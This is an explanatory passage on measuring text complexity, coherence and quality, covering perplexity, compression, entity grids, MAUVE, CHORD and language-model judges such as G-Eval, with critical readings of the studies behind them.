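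perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens))

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a short text. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. As Tutone and colleagues explain, a perplexity of k means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among k equally likely tokens. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Perplexity can't be calculated by hand for Answers A and B, because the probabilities have to come from a model.

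As with surprisal, low perplexity does not mean that a text is true. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* describes perplexity as capturing only short-range connections between tokens, so a contradiction between distant sentences may barely affect it. Stock phrases also lower perplexity, as they did in the nonsense that He and colleagues strung together, so low perplexity alone is a poor reason to choose a text generator.

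### Is machine text more complex than human text?

Researchers have often used these scores to compare human and machine writing, and the result depends on which score they use. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured gzip ratio and perplexity on 200 English texts. The machine texts were more complex by compression, with a mean gzip ratio of 0.587 compared with 0.541 for the human texts, but less complex by perplexity, with a mean of 30.2 under GPT-2 compared with 40.0. The gzip difference was larger than the typical spread within either group (0.03 to 0.04), while the two groups' perplexity values overlapped heavily.

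The two results are compatible because the scores use different information. Gzip detects only repetition within the text itself, whereas GPT-2's predictions also reflect which words usually follow one another in English. A text that keeps introducing new words, each the one most readers would expect, therefore compresses poorly but has low perplexity. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models write this way, with predictable continuations drawn from a wide vocabulary.

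Length may explain part of the gzip result. The machine texts averaged 50.2 verbs and the human texts 61.6, so the machine texts were probably shorter, and shorter texts compress less. Length also affects the study's other complexity score, the type-token ratio for verbs. This ratio was 0.572 for human texts, 0.762 for machine texts and 0.924 for machine texts that a model had rewritten three times to sound more human. The rewritten texts averaged only 18.1 verbs, and verbs are less likely to repeat in such short texts.

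Another experiment by Creanga and Dinu gives the verb score more support. They had one model explain 100 topics for a small child, in a neutral style and in the manner of a PhD. The neutral and PhD texts had similar average lengths, 197 and 184 tokens, but the verb score rose from 0.818 for the neutral texts to 0.948 for the PhD texts. The score does seem to rise when a model is asked for more elaborate prose. The experiment did not test whether the PhD versions explained the topics any better.

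Hadad and colleagues found the opposite result with gzip in a February 2026 study that controlled for length. They compared human-written passages with continuations by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and related models, using documents of 466 to 489 words. On average, the models' texts compressed more than the human ones. The gap grew with length. After about 20 sentences, the gzip ratio of human text levelled off, while that of machine text kept falling.

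A second comparison covered 9,279 Wikipedia articles and their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites. The gap was clearest around 50 sentences and narrowed again towards 500. Hadad and colleagues attribute this partly to the model rewriting mainly the beginnings of articles, which leaves more of the human original in long ones.

The difference disappeared or reversed in short, informal writing. Hadad and colleagues compared 20,000 human posts from Reddit with 20,000 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. At some lengths, the agents' posts had slightly higher gzip ratios than the human posts, as in Creanga and Dinu's data. Short posts leave little room for repeated phrasing, and the agents may also have had instructions to write casually.

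This is a plausible explanation for the conflict between the two studies. Creanga and Dinu mixed encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts, scientific abstracts and peer reviews, did not report matching their lengths, and took most of their machine text from Bloomz, a much older model. Hadad and colleagues matched length in their main comparison and used later models. Their comparison is the better guide to texts of several hundred words. However, only a test with both sets of texts cut to equal lengths could show how much of the conflict comes from length and how much from genre or model.

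Different scores can give different results on the same texts. In Hadad and colleagues' matched documents, human and machine text had about the same word entropy, but their gzip ratios differed. GPT models used a comparatively varied vocabulary but still wrote more compressible text, which suggests that they repeated patterns of phrasing more than single words.

Readability and grammar scores also disagree on whether models write more complex text than people do. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave language models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or just the title of a discussion on the forum "Explain Like I'm 5", and had the models write the rest. Compared with the human originals, the Flesch-Kincaid grade of the models' text was higher for Wikipedia, lower for the forum, and similar or slightly higher for news. For news, the models' sentences had deeper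 grammatical trees on average but a slightly lower Yngve score, which counts how often a sentence branches to the left, so these two measures support opposite conclusions about whether models or journalists write more complex news. The most consistent finding was that the models' scores clustered more tightly around their average than the human scores did on nearly every measure.

### Evidence on quality

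Automated essay graders are an early example of what can go wrong when a program rewards complex language. They predict an examiner's mark from measurable features of an essay, such as its length and vocabulary. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial graders gave its essays high marks.

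A formula can give such text a high score. "Notwithstanding multiplicity, the epistemology of prime numbers inevitably exemplifies a profound taxonomy of civilization" means nothing, but its 14 words and 42 syllables give it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 25, far above either answer about primes. Nearly all its words are different, so it would also score high on vocabulary variety.

In a more recent test on fiction, Tutone and colleagues collected 100 stories by human writers and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. They had 115 people rate the stories from 1 to 5, without knowing who wrote them, on 11 criteria including creativity, fluency, effectiveness and surprise. Most correlations between these ratings and seven automatic scores were between −0.2 and 0.2.

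Perplexity correlated most strongly with effectiveness, at −0.23. People rated the more predictable stories slightly more effective, but perplexity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in those ratings. The length-adjusted vocabulary score was also negatively correlated with ratings for originality and surprise, though not significantly. The largest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration (richness of detail), which counts against treating structural variety as a sign of rich writing. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity.

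The human ratings in this study are a rough measure. The 441 evaluations come to about two per story, and tastes in fiction differ, so much of the variation between stories may be disagreement between raters, which weakens correlations. For illustration, if only 40% of the variation in the averaged ratings reflected real differences between the stories, a true correlation of −0.36 would appear as −0.23. Also, 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian translation, which may have changed the wording they judged. A better study might find somewhat stronger correlations, but they would have to be much stronger before anyone could use perplexity or vocabulary to pick out the better of two stories.

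The results for the 100 machine-written stories alone matter most for choosing among language model outputs, and these correlations are even weaker. Only one score correlated with human ratings beyond 0.2 in either direction. It uses embeddings to measure how much a story's sentences differ in meaning, and stories with more varied sentences got lower ratings for fluency and effectiveness. Perplexity, the vocabulary score and the grammar scores had almost no correlation with readers' ratings.

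Other studies instead compare machine writing with human writing. For *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) collected essays from 240 people on whether broad knowledge is better than specialization. Half were native English speakers, and equal numbers had a high-school diploma, a bachelor's degree, a master's degree or a doctorate as their highest qualification. Four ChatGPT models wrote 30 essays each on the same question. One of the six measures was the average TTR over every run of 50 words, which, judging by the figures, is given as the number of different words per 50. The table shows the averages for native speakers with a high-school diploma, native speakers with a doctorate, and each of the four models.

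| Writers | Words per essay | Different words per 50 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma | 274 | 38.4 |
| Doctorate | 287 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 501 | 45.0 |

All four models used a more varied vocabulary than the people did, and the two newer models differed most from them. The models also repeated words at longer intervals. A simple classifier that used four measures unaffected by essay length correctly labeled essays as human or model-written in 97% of test cases. Some earlier studies that Kendro and colleagues cite found less varied vocabulary in machine text than in human text, so the direction of the difference may depend on the model and the task.

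But nobody graded the essays, so the study can't show whether a more varied vocabulary made them better. A company that cited the table as proof that its newer models write well would be assuming that distance from human writing is an improvement, when it could be a fault if the goal is natural-sounding text.

Comparing the human writers with one another comes a little closer to testing quality, assuming that people with doctorates write better essays on average than people who left education after high school. None of the six measures differed significantly between the groups, and the classifier predicted a writer's level of education correctly 26% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kendro and colleagues point out that the question required no special knowledge and that the writers received a flat fee, which may have encouraged them to finish quickly. The essays may therefore have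 been of similar quality at every level of education, which would explain the similar scores.

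## Coherence scores computed from the text

Unlike most vocabulary scores, a coherence score should change when someone shuffles a text. Older methods detect visible connections between neighbouring sentences, such as a shared subject or topic. Newer ones use numbers a language model computes while processing the text. An easy first check for the older methods is to shuffle the sentences of Answer B, the false proof about primes, and see whether the score falls.

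### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), based a score on the idea that coherent texts keep returning to the same people and things. Their entity grid is a table with one row for each sentence and one column for each entity, meaning a person, thing or idea that the text mentions. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of that sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has another role, and a dash if it is absent. Here is a short text and its grid:

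> Ana bought a bicycle. The bicycle had a flat tyre. A mechanic repaired the tyre. The mechanic sent a bill.

| Sentence | Ana | bicycle | tyre | mechanic | bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | S | O | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | O | S | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | S | O |

A transition is a pair of consecutive entries in one column. For example, the bicycle goes from O to S between the first two sentences. Five entities and three steps between sentences make 15 transitions. The entity appears in both sentences in three of these transitions (20%), enters in three, drops out in three and is absent from both sentences in six.

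In a different order, the sentences read "The bicycle had a flat tyre. The mechanic sent a bill. Ana bought a bicycle. A mechanic repaired the tyre." No entity now appears in two neighbouring sentences, so the 20% falls to zero.

The full method distinguishes the four symbols, which gives 16 kinds of transition, and calculates how often each kind occurs. A program then learns from example texts which frequencies go with coherent writing, so the score depends on those examples as well as on the text. Barzilay and Lapata reported good results for putting sentences in order, judging the coherence of summaries and assessing readability.

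In Answer B, the main entities are f(n), which appears in four of the eight sentences, and f(n − 1), which appears in three. Counting both, an entity carries over from one sentence to the next four times. Shuffling the sentences at random would reduce this to 2.25 times on average, so it should usually lower the score, provided the program treats formulas as entities.

The grid can't detect the error in the proof. The false sentence is "A number built in this way has no factors other than 1 and itself, so f(n) is prime." Correcting it to "A number built in this way can have factors other than 1 and itself, so f(n) may not be prime" leaves the grid unchanged, because both versions mention the same entities in the same roles.

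A grid that only matches nouns can also miss coherence. The earlier example about Sydney went from the capital to the federal parliament to visitors who want to watch a debate. Neither its sentences nor the unrelated ones about Canberra, copper and the number seven share any nouns, so nothing carries over in either grid. Readers connect the Sydney sentences because they know that parliaments sit in capitals and hold debates.

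### Similarity of neighbouring sentences

Embeddings can connect sentences that share a topic but no words. A simple score is the average cosine similarity between each sentence and the next:

score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁)

Here n is the number of sentences and eᵢ is the embedding of sentence i. Suppose three sentences have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarities between neighbouring sentences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7. If the last two sentences swap places, the similarities are 0 and 0.6 and the score falls to 0.3.

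Repetition maximises this score. A text that repeats "By induction, every value is prime" eight times gets a perfect 1, higher than Answer B or any other text with some variety. The score drops when a writer moves on to a new topic, even at the right moment.

Shuffling the sentences in Answer B would probably lower its score only a little, because nearly all of them are about the same few numbers. Shuffling changes which sentences are neighbours but leaves their eight embeddings the same. Eight sentences form 28 pairs, seven of which are neighbours in any order, and the average score over all possible orders equals the average similarity of the 28 pairs. So, on average, shuffling lowers the score only to the extent that the original neighbours were more alike than other pairs. The score would fall more for an essay that covers several topics in turn.

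In the study by Tutone and colleagues, stories with more varied sentences got lower fluency ratings. This suggests that readers like some similarity between sentences, but not that text is best when its sentences are most similar.

### Telling original text from shuffled text

A third method trains a model to tell documents by human writers from copies with the sentences in random order. A new text's coherence score is the model's estimate of the probability that the text is an original. The method needs no human ratings, because the developer knows which texts are shuffled. According to Liu and colleagues, research on coherence scores developed largely around this task and a similar one, in which a model must spot a sentence from an unrelated document.

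One such score comes from *RoViST* (2022), a set of metrics for stories about pictures. Its developers trained ALBERT, a small language model, to distinguish sentences in their original order from a shuffled copy. In one story, two neighbouring sentences had different topics but scored 0.90 for coherence, because one followed the other in a narrative style. The developers concluded that the model had learned more than topic similarity. One example is weak evidence for that, but the training method makes it possible, since the original and the shuffled copy have the same topics.

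A model trained this way should easily tell Answer B from a shuffled version. "Then" and "Because" have to follow something, "By induction" belongs near the end, and the definition of f(n) has to come before its use. But a model can learn such cues without learning anything about proofs. Answer B has these cues in the right places in its original order, so it would probably score high despite the false sentence.

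The training labels are also rough. Moving "f(0) = 41, which is prime" to just before the last sentence of Answer B would leave the argument reading as well as before, but the new version would be labeled incoherent. A false or contradictory document is labeled coherent as long as its sentences are in their original order.

Current language models seldom write sentences in a random order, so a score trained to detect shuffled sentences may rate nearly all their outputs highly. Fluent text is more likely to contradict itself or confuse cause with effect. Liu and colleagues note that tests of existing coherence scores have covered these faults less systematically than sentence order and topic.

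### Comparing collections of texts

MAUVE and CHORD compare a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones rather than scoring single texts. Both rely on the assumption that better text is more like human text.

MAUVE turns every text into an embedding; the standard version uses GPT-2 for this. It then groups similar texts from the human and machine collections into clusters and compares how each collection is spread over them. A score near 1 means the two spreads are nearly the same. The score goes down if, for example, 30% of the human texts but only 5% of the machine texts fall into one cluster.

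The result can depend heavily on how much of each text the program uses. When Liu and colleagues cut texts to 384 tokens, the GPT-2-large texts had a MAUVE score of 0.58 and ranked last of seven collections. With a limit of 512 tokens, they scored 0.83 and ranked fifth.

CHORD, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, replaces the general-purpose embeddings with ones meant to reflect coherence. The program puts each text into a fixed prompt that ends with a request to say what the paragraph, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word". It then runs the prompt through a language model, normally Qwen3.5-27B, without generating an answer.

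CHORD instead uses a hidden state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. CHORD takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token from layer 62 of 64, a list of 5,120 numbers. At that point the model is about to sum up the paragraph in one word, so the list should contain a summary of the paragraph, with coherence as a large part of it.

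The last step is to compare the hidden states of the machine texts with those of the human texts. CHORD first defines the similarity of two hidden states a and b as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

This is 1 when the two are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets the scale, and Liu and colleagues set it to the median distance between human texts. The score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

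MMD² = average k among machine texts + average k among human texts − 2 × average k between machine and human texts

Suppose each text is represented by one number, with the human texts at 0 and 1, the machine texts at 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The average similarity within each collection is 0.80, counting each text's similarity to itself, and the average between the collections is 0.22. MMD² is then 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. If the machine texts were also at 0 and 1, MMD² would be zero.

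### Results for CHORD

To test CHORD, Liu and colleagues took 500 human-written passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in nine ways. A language model rewrote up to three sentences per passage to make each of the first four kinds of damage, and paraphrased up to three as a harmless control. Simple rules produced the other five kinds. The table shows how strongly three scores responded to the most severe version of each edit, where one unit is the ordinary variation between samples of human text.

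| Edit | GPT-2 perplexity | MAUVE (GPT-2) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of another sentence | 1.1 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Reversal of cause and effect | 0.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Sentence that does not follow | 0.5 | 21.0 | 331 |
| Off-topic sentence | 1.8 | 18.9 | 79.7 |
| Sentences in a new order | 7.4 | 24.5 | 358 |
| Words in a new order | 46.9 | 1.1 | 740 |
| Duplicated sentences | 62.4 | 56.5 | 857 |
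| Sentences from weaker language models | 62.4 | 35.8 | 1,150 |
| Sentences from unrelated documents | 35.9 | 44.9 | 1,082 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 6.0 |

Perplexity responded to scrambled words and repetition, but it responded slightly less to contradictions than to harmless paraphrases, so it could not identify contradictions on this test. The GPT-2 version of MAUVE responded far more to a paraphrase than to scrambled words. Only CHORD responded clearly more to each of the nine kinds of damage than to the paraphrase.

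The most severe reordering affected every sentence in a passage, while the paraphrase affected at most three, so the paraphrase is a fair control only for the first four rows. But CHORD also passed with a milder reordering of about 10% of the sentences, where its response was 67.1. CHORD did worst on reversed causes, which its scores did not reliably distinguish from the heaviest paraphrase when only one sentence was changed.

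The damage labels are not always exact. The published example of a reversed cause replaces "You may opt out at any time" with "You may opt in at any time", which changes the meaning but doesn't swap a cause with an effect. None of the nine kinds resembles the false step in Answer B, which stays on topic and doesn't contradict anything else in the proof.

One Qwen model wrote the edits and another computed the hidden states, so CHORD might have been responding only to the editor's style. Liu and colleagues therefore used a model from the company Mistral to redo the four kinds of damage made by rewriting. CHORD's response to contradictions was again far larger than its response to paraphrases (151 versus 9.5), which makes that explanation unlikely.

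CHORD depends on a capable model and on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested 40 versions of the damage, counting each level of severity separately. Qwen3.5-27B passed on 38 of them with the coherence prompt, and on 29 when they took the last token's hidden state without any prompt. GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model, passed on only two with the coherence prompt, and for 27 versions its response to the paraphrase was reliably larger than its response to the damage.

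The prompt also reduces the problem that He and colleagues found in MAUVE, whose scores changed a lot when the end of a text was damaged but hardly at all when the start was. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, an off-topic sentence at the end had 16.4 times the effect of one at the start without a prompt, and 1.7 times with the coherence prompt.

Liu and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B rate each passage from 0 to 10 as a judge model. The average rating separated all nine kinds of damage from the paraphrase too, with a response of 16.2 to contradictions and 0.3 to paraphrases. CHORD's response was five times larger than the judge's for contradictions, but twenty times larger for paraphrases. A user who needs a rating for each text may therefore prefer the judge, which provides one.

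A model's probabilities can still contain information about coherence, even though perplexity failed this test. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* compared the perplexity of the same story event after a context that fitted it and after one that did not. For every model in the study, perplexity was higher after the unfitting context. Comparing identical sentences removes differences in wording, and measuring only one sentence keeps the effect from being averaged out over a whole passage. However, a user scoring an ordinary output does not know which sentence to check and has no coherent version to compare it with.

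### Agreement with human judgments

Damage tests use artificial faults, so Liu and colleagues also compared CHORD with 3,240 human judgments from an earlier study of ordinary machine text. In that study, readers saw two continuations of the same opening and picked the one that made more sense. The continuations came from people and from eight GPT-2 settings (four model sizes, each with two ways of picking the next token). CHORD's ranking of the eight settings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

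That figure is based on eight settings, which form 28 pairs. CHORD put 27 of those pairs in the same order as the human judges. Fréchet-BERT Distance, an older score that compares the average and spread of two sets of embeddings, had a correlation of 0.93, which corresponds to 26 pairs, one fewer than CHORD.

In the damage test, Fréchet-BERT Distance had a response of 0.2 to both contradictions and paraphrases. It still ranked the GPT-2 settings almost as well as CHORD did, so the settings evidently differ in ways that a score can pick up without detecting contradictions. The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that CHORD can rank these models, but it doesn't show that CHORD's sensitivity to contradictions helps it do so.

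A second comparison included models that produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. CHORD placed human text closest to the human reference collection, followed by two GPT-2 models and then four of these refining models. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of human and machine texts without knowing which was which. They preferred the human text in 47.5% of judgments against GPT-2 and in 88.8% against the refining models, which fits CHORD's order. MAUVE, however, ranked two of the refining models above both GPT-2 models.

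The largest generator in either comparison was GPT-2 XL, with about 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Text from GPT-2 often wanders or contradicts itself. The faults in current models' text are much subtler, so it is still unknown whether CHORD can rank those models by coherence.

### Limits of CHORD

CHORD compares collections of texts, so it can't score a single answer such as Answer B. It could compare 500 proofs by a language model with 500 proofs by mathematicians, but the result would not show which of the model's proofs were incoherent. The result also depends on the human collection, so two results are comparable only if they use the same one.

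A high CHORD score means that the machine texts differ from the human ones, not necessarily that they are worse. A model's score could also rise if it wrote more coherently than the people in the reference collection. The difference may also involve something other than coherence. Liu and colleagues replaced half of the answers in a collection of safe chatbot replies and found that CHORD's score, with its usual coherence prompt, rose 135 units more when the replacements were unsafe than when they were safe. They describe the score as "coherence-aware" instead of "coherence-only".

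Liu and colleagues state that coherence does not imply factual accuracy. They also tried a version for accuracy, in which the prompt contains a source text and an answer based on it. Answers with a wrong number, a wrong name or a flipped negation gave responses of 259, 112 and 381 respectively, compared with −0.4 for correct answers in different words. This version needs a reliable source for every answer, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

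### Human and machine stories

*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) again used visible connections in the text, but combined several of them. It compared human stories about 60 sequences of film images with stories by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each story had one segment of text per image. The table gives the human average and the range of the five models' averages. A final rescaling keeps every measure below 1.

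| Measure | How it works | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring entities | Average mentions per recurring entity, divided by the number of such entities | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Variety of relations | Kinds of relation between neighbouring segments (such as cause or time), divided by the number of relations | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Topic switching | Share of steps between segments at which the topic changes | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
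| Character persistence | How steadily and widely the characters appear in the text | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Link to the images | How closely the text matches the characters and things in the images | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 |
| Average of all five | | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 |

People scored highest on every measure except the link to the images, on which four of the five models scored higher. Ilinykh and colleagues suggest that human writers go beyond what the images show.

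The five measures probably don't all measure coherence. One rewards topic switching, so a list of unrelated statements would get its highest possible value. A score based on the similarity of neighbouring sentences would instead penalise each change of topic. The measure of recurring entities ignores order. In the text about Ana's bicycle, three entities recur with two mentions each, so the ratio before rescaling is 2/3 whether or not the text is shuffled.

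Length may explain part of the difference between people and models. The human stories averaged 76 words and the machine stories 177. Longer stories tend to have more recurring entities, which lowers the first measure.

A second experiment reduced the gap in length by giving new human writers and the same models more detailed instructions. Their texts averaged 165 and 203 words, respectively. On the 54 image sequences that the researchers kept, the human score fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for recurring entities and from 0.42 to 0.34 for topic switching. People still had the highest overall average, at 0.48, but GPT-4o was close behind at 0.46.

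The researchers had dropped the other six sequences because a classifier flagged at least one human story in each as probably machine-written. This was a sensible precaution against paid writers using chatbots, but it may also have removed genuine human stories that resembled machine text, which would make the remaining difference look larger.

Ilinykh and colleagues also measured perplexity with three of the models, and the human stories were less predictable under all three. Under Qwen3-VL, for example, the human stories written with the short instructions had an average perplexity of 13.6, while the averages for the five models' stories ranged from 3.1 to 4.3. Some of the human stories may have been in the models' training data, but that should have made them more predictable, so it can't explain the result. Treating low perplexity as a sign of coherence would therefore put the machine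 stories ahead of the human stories, even though the human stories rank first on the average of the five measures.

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026), a co-author of the study, concludes that human stories are less predictable and more cohesive than machine ones. He suggests that this may support the intuition that human writing is more original and reflects deeper understanding. The claim about predictability has good support, since three models gave the same result. The claim about cohesion depends on the validity of the five measures, which the researchers did not compare with readers' ratings of the stories. The inference to originality is weaker still, because high perplexity has other causes. For example, shuffling the words of a machine-written story would also raise its perplexity.

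## Asking a language model to rate coherence and quality

Unlike CHORD, a judge model can rate a single output, and it can do so on any criterion a person can describe. This helps explain why judge models have become so common.

### Setting up a judge

The user first defines the criterion, because a prompt that only names "coherence" leaves its meaning up to the model. For example, the user might define coherence as "how well the sentences connect and follow from one another, whether or not the claims are true". The user then sets a scale, such as 1 to 5, and defines at least the lowest and highest ratings.

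The judge can rate outputs one at a time or compare two and pick the better one. Rating ten outputs takes ten ratings, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Unless the judge may declare a tie, a comparison always favours one output, even if both are incoherent. Comparisons therefore suit choosing between outputs, while single ratings suit deciding whether an output is good enough.

Judge models sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of judge models, cites many studies of this bias. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge prefers Answer B, the false proof about primes, to the correct Answer A in 70 of 100 runs when B comes first and in 50 of 100 when B comes second (invented figures). B's average is 60%, and the 20-point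 difference between the two orders is the effect of position.

Asking the model to explain its ratings also helps. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ratings when it had to explain them. But an explanation can sound plausible without reflecting how the model arrived at the rating.

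### G-Eval and SummEval

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) is an influential version of this procedure. GPT-4 was given a description of the task and a definition of the criterion, and wrote a list of evaluation steps. It then received those steps with a news article and a summary, and rated the summary from 1 to 5.

Judges usually give whole numbers, so many outputs end up with the same rating. G-Eval separates them by weighting each possible rating s by its probability p(s):

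score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge gives a summary a rating of 3 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.3, the summary's score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. A second summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same ratings scores 3.9, although the most likely rating is 4 for both.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking for each rating 20 times. With a sample this small, the two summaries in the example would be tied or in the wrong order about one time in five.

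The researchers tested G-Eval on SummEval (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built to test automatic scores. It contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Experts and paid online workers rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows item-level Spearman correlations between each method's scores and the human ratings. UniEval is a smaller model trained specifically for evaluation.

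| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Both models did much better than word overlap, but GPT-4's correlation for coherence was barely higher than UniEval's (0.582 versus 0.575). G-Eval's special features also helped only slightly. Its correlation for coherence fell from 0.582 to 0.560 without the probability weighting and to 0.564 without the self-written steps. Chiang and Lee found that such steps do not always help.

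SummEval is now mostly of historical interest. Its summaries come from systems published between 2017 and 2019, and one summary ends a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera". A judge that can spot such faults may still miss the faults of current models. The dataset is also public, so newer judges may have seen its ratings in training. Chehbouni and colleagues note that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much such exposure inflates judges' results.

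### Does a coherence rating measure coherence?

A judge's coherence rating might reflect general quality more than coherence. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that seem to show this. Five language models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, rated every sentence. People rated 12 sentences per model for accuracy, nuance and coherence, and their composite score is the average of the three. All averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

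| Model | Judge: coherence | People: coherence | People: composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 4.997 | 4.167 | 3.481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.882 | 4.056 | 3.583 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.000 | 4.778 | 4.046 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.994 | 4.861 | 3.778 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5.000 | 4.833 | 3.944 |

Across five models, the judge's coherence ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with human coherence ratings and 0.67 with the human composite. The p-values, the chance of a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no relation, are 0.55 and 0.22. Approximate 95% confidence intervals, from the formula for Pearson's r, are −0.77 to 0.94 and −0.52 to 0.98. With so few models, the study can't show that the two correlations differ or that either is above zero.

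The order of the models also depends on tiny differences. The judge ranked Llama below Command R+ by 0.003, or about two points in total over 712 sentences. Three more points for Llama would have raised the correlation with human coherence from 0.36 to 0.67, and with the composite from 0.67 to 0.87.

The judge's faithfulness and correctness ratings each had a 0.90 correlation with human coherence ratings, with a reported p-value of 0.04. That p-value matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for only five models. Ten of the 120 possible orders of five models give a correlation at least this far from zero, so the exact p-value is 0.083. The researchers also calculated 20 correlations, and a few strong ones can easily arise by chance among that many.

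The ratings of single sentences are more informative. The judge gave its top score for coherence to 59 of the 60 sentences that people also rated, so the rating could hardly distinguish between them. In its explanations, the judge typically called a sentence coherent if it contained no contradiction or reasoning error, whereas the human raters considered whether it was clear, well formed and appropriate in context. A single sentence also leaves little room for a failure to connect one sentence to the next, so longer outputs would be a fairer test.

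The prompt can also cause a rating to mix criteria. G-Eval defines coherence in terms of structure and organization, but the evaluation steps the model generated include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points. A well-organized summary that leaves out a key point could therefore lose marks for coherence. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language model judges often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused qualities such as fluency and relevance.

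A user can check whether a judge confuses coherence with correctness by having it rate two texts that differ only in whether they are true. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" and "harbour" to "lake" corrects the facts without changing the links between sentences. If the judge gives the corrected text a higher coherence rating, the rating partly measures correctness.

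### Length, vocabulary and style

Judges may also favour certain styles of writing. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, simulated peer review of 100 human-written papers submitted to a machine learning conference and 100 papers by language models on the same topics. The model-written papers contained predicted experimental results, because running the experiments would have taken too long. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the reviewers, gave the model-written papers an average score of 6.21 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.94. In pairs on the same topic, the model-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%.

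The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. Two annotators judged each pair, so the split was 17 judgments to 10, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also favors cases where the judge is especially likely to have erred. The check shows that the judge's large leads were unreliable, but not that people generally prefer the human papers.

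Across all 200 papers, the scores had weak correlations with several of the complexity measures described earlier:

- variety of single words: 0.28
- average dependency distance: 0.20
- Flesch-Kincaid grade: 0.19
- length of the paper: −0.19
- share of subordinate clauses: −0.27

Li and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the judge prefers concise papers with varied and complex language. But the model-written papers got higher scores and were also shorter, with more varied vocabulary, longer dependency distances and fewer subordinate clauses. Each of these features would therefore correlate with the score even if the judge ignored it. Correlations within each group of papers would be more informative.

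In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, a language model rephrased parts of the human papers while preserving the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the simulated acceptance threshold of 6. This suggests that wording alone can affect the score. It doesn't show which feature of the wording mattered, and some of the rephrased passages may have been clearer.

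G-Eval similarly rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above those by freelance writers on average, even for articles where human judges had preferred the writer's version. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the judges barely agreed with one another about these summaries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard.

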